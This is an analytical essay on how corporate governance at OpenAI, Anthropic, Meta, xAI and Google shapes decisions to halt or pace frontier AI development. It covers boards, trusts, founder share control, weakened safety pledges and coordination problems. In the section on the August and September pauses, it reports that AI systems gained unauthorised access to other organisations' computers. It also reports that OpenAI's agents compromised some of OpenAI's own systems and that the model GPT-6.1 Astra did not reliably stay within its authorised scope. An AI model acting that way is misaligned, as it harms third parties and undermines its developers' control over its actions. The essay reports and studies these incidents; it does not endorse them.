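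Courts can threaten companies too. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Elon Musk, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found, sought up to $134 billion in damages and asked the court to remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from their posts and reverse the company's conversion to a for-profit structure.

Companies can also own parts of their rivals. Google competes with Anthropic but holds a stake worth more than $100 billion at Anthropic's IPO price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would lower Google's enmity, because Google gains something if Anthropic wins. Staff also move between rivals. OpenAI's head of preparedness, who works on severe risks from its models, joined from Anthropic in February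 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Very few great powers have ceased to exist, as Taliaferro observed, but companies often fail or change hands. Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026. The pressure to race also varies by company. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and could survive a bad year in AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI.

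### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts that he returned five days later after employees protested. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

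OpenAI's directors had the legal right to choose a new chief executive, but they could not make researchers work for that person, and Microsoft had the money and computers to let the researchers continue their work there. Ripsman's rule that the most influential groups are those that can remove a leader or block a policy fits this case well, although the group restored a leader. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since OpenAI had been planning a sale that would let them cash in some of their shares.

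It is hard to say whether the pressure to race defeated a concern for safety at OpenAI. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid", and it was not trying to stop a particular model. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year. Former directors have since testified that they raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes, according to Courthouse News, but they were also worried about Altman's honesty.

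### OpenAI's foundation

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified in 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. OpenAI had originally proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. State officials therefore preserved an internal check that OpenAI's leaders had been ready to give up.

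The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out the main terms:

- The foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, up to halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

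The committee's power over a training run is less explicit. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment" and has a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, which could well include training. But OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, has since provided some evidence. He testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. We don't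 know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted, so we can't tell whether OpenAI lost any ground to its rivals as a result.

The committee's independence is a weaker point. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every foundation director except Kolter was also to sit on the company's board, at least at first. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee of part-time directors has its own staff. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer thinks the committee has real power but may lack the will to use it against investors and the company. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so two foundation directors are now not members of the company's board.

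The foundation also has money at stake. It received 26 percent of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion at the time, and will get more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Because it wants to fund charitable work, it has reason to hope that the company grows quickly. Under the agreements, the safety committee must ignore this financial interest, but its members may have to consider it in their other roles.

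### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and can remove a majority of the board, currently four of the seven directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that the trust does not manage the company from day to day. To stop a training run, a trustee would have to get the trust to persuade or replace its directors, who would then have to order the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop it.

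Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one empty seat as of late October. The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be well placed to notice if an executive misleads them, but they would probably depend on others to tell them whether a model is safe.

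Separately from the trust, the seven founders together hold one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share. If no majority of them agrees, the share's votes divide in the same way as the public's, so a disagreement among the founders could give outside investors the deciding vote. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

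This arrangement lasts as long as enough founders stay. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if the founders' holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, and their special share lapses when it ends. The trust, which has no expiry date, would then face less opposition.

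### Founders in charge at Meta, xAI and Google

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, so outside shareholders cannot replace the board against his wishes. Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which owns xAI. Either man can stop a model, but very few people could force him to. Snyder thought a single dictator, with nobody to restrain him, might be either cautious or reckless, and the same is true of these founders.

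Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half the votes in Alphabet, which owns the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that year. Alphabet's executives can therefore halt or speed up a model, and the laboratory has no outside trust or foundation to appeal to.

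| Developer | Who can halt a model | Who can replace those people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive, company board and, for releases, the foundation's safety committee | The foundation's board | Largely the same people sit on both boards |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and board | The trust for four directors, mainly the founders for the other three | The trust can act only through directors |
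| Meta and xAI | The founder | Hardly anyone while he keeps control | Everything depends on one person's judgement |
| Google | Google's and Alphabet's executives | Alphabet's board, which two founders can outvote | No outside body has a safety mission |

### What going public changed

Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been publicly traded for many years. Two more AI developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports.

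Anthropic created the founders' share just before its listing, guaranteeing the founders a majority on general votes just as outsiders could start buying in. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes that the company's structure also makes an unwanted merger harder. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for a company with a duty to the public. The shares sold for $83 and opened at $111.50, so the duty did not obviously lower the price, though we don't know what they would have fetched without it.

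Investors can still pressure a company without outvoting anyone. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from the listing. Together, these are about three times the $69.8 billion due within a year, so Anthropic could afford to delay a model for some months. The other $825 billion or so will be much harder to pay unless revenue keeps growing, which probably requires releasing better models.

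Daily changes in the share price may also affect employees, who own part of the company. Some could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, while longer restrictions applied to most of the rest. An employee waiting to sell has a reason to dislike a pause that would lower the price, but one who is already rich can more easily afford to resign in protest.

A public benefit corporation's duty to the public gives outsiders little protection. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the company for failing to balance profit against its other duties. People an unsafe model might harm can't sue under that rule to stop its release.

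OpenAI may go public in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain, which calls for confirmation that the foundation will keep its powers. The agreement with California requires the foundation to give 21 days' notice before it consents to losing its sole right to appoint the company's directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to object, but the agreement does not prohibit the change.

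### Promises that gave way

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its public set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

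The new rule resembles the behaviour of the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. A reasonable argument for the rule is that if a careful developer stops while a careless one is level with it, the careless one may reach the dangerous stage first. But the leading developers are often close together, so a pledge that applies only to a company with a clear lead may rarely apply. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether it had such a lead. The trust and the public benefit charter already existed in February, and neither prevented the change.

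OpenAI's promises also became less demanding in one respect. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls this a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework, which sets out OpenAI's rules for deciding when a model is safe. The older framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and it covers models that only employees use. The newer one omits the requirement to stop development and applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases.

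OpenAI did not withdraw the older framework, so this is weaker evidence of retreat than Anthropic's change. But California can penalise the company for breaking the newer one. A company that faces penalties for broken promises has good reason to promise less, which is a drawback of laws that let developers write their own safety rules.

### The pauses of August and September

Both companies slowed some of their work later in the year, after their AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers.

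| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations |
| September | OpenAI | Announced a wider pause covering training and some uses of its most capable models |
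| September | OpenAI | Shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October |

OpenAI described the August measures in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI said it would end the September pause only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

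These decisions gave rivals time to gain ground. They were also narrower than a general halt. Anthropic paused only some kinds of training, and OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks. Brief pauses like these fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader may slow down alone for a while if the danger is high enough.

### What caused the restraint?

OpenAI's written rules partly explain the August pause. OpenAI paused some training and evaluation as its model Astra approached the critical level for cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework. The framework gave staff a reason to pause, but it contained no safeguards for models at that level, so they had to improvise what to do next. OpenAI had said it would add these safeguards before any model reached that level, but it classed Astra as critical without having done so.

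It is unclear how much OpenAI's foundation contributed. In September, Not For Private Gain said it was still unclear whether the safety committee had played any role in the events that led to the incident, although OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. Staff had noticed suspicious activity during an evaluation in June and advised that it did not need to stop. OpenAI slowed down only after another company had reported the harm publicly. Publicity may have forced it to act, or its leaders may not have understood how serious the problem was until then.

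The companies also had legal reasons to be careful. Two attorneys general were supervising OpenAI's commitments, and California could fine the company for breaking its newer framework. Moran reports that advocacy organisations have sued Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic has warned investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure.

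Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion causes $6 trillion of harm, its shareholders can lose at most $1.5 trillion, a quarter of the damage, so fear of lawsuits gives them too little reason to prevent it. They would bear the full cost of a smaller incident that caused $10 billion of harm. Liability may therefore help explain why companies responded to incidents like those of 2026, but it would be a poor defence against a much worse one.

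Staff had bargaining power too, because skilled AI researchers are scarce. Reis notes that Google employees pressed the company in 2018 to withdraw from Project Maven, a military AI programme, but also cites evidence that workers have resisted such projects less in recent years. At OpenAI, employees' objections had already led Brockman to back out of a political donation. An employees' letter in 2026 had almost the same title as Amodei's essay, "Pacing the Frontier". Such a letter puts pressure on a company only if its leaders think the signatories might leave or refuse to work. OpenAI's employees used such a threat in 2023 to bring back the chief executive.

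There is little sign that either company paused because the other had. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, three days before Anthropic published its account of its own pause. OpenAI's condition for ending the September pause concerned its own safeguards, not what its rivals were doing. Still, each company knew the other had similar problems, which probably made both less worried about losing ground.

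The simplest explanation is that the incidents made caution profitable. Few customers would want a model that might break into someone else's computers, and OpenAI's agents had also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems. A company with no foundation, trust or safety mission might have paused for the same reasons. Meta, whose founder answers to no foundation or trust, also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

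The two delays that Kolter's committee requested could be better evidence that governance can resist the pressure to race, because he described them as the committee's own decisions. To judge them, we would need to know what the company's executives wanted and whether a rival was about to release something similar.

### Could developers slow down together?

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei argued that if slowing down gained the industry "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, researchers could use the time to make disaster much less likely. He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that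 the company will accept these evaluators but will not slow frontier development on its own.

This is close to the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both firms would be better off slowing down but neither can make that happen alone. Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Such statements are easy to make. An evaluator inside each company could make a later agreement easier to trust, because rivals would be more likely to learn about a secret training run. The White House accord that their companies signed later that month did not set a common pace.

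Zuckerberg disagreed. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and cited Meta's delay of its own Muse model. His position is coherent, since a company can fix an unsafe model without asking its competitors to wait, but it is harder to maintain if the repair takes a year and a rival's model is almost ready. Supporters of a joint slowdown would also have to persuade Zuckerberg personally, because he controls Meta and other shareholders cannot outvote him.

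A voluntary agreement among competitors to delay their products may also break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from restricting supply together. Treaties between states do not have this problem. If it were willing, Congress could permit such an agreement or require every developer to follow the same rule, which would give companies a way out of their race that governments lack in theirs.

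When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei made a stronger promise than the one in his essay. He said the company would pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz finds a different emphasis in the filing, which says Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI development. The promise is also in tension with the February policy, which made a pause depend on having a lead. It will be seriously tested if Anthropic has a model that customers want but its own researchers doubt, and a competitor is already selling one just as capable.
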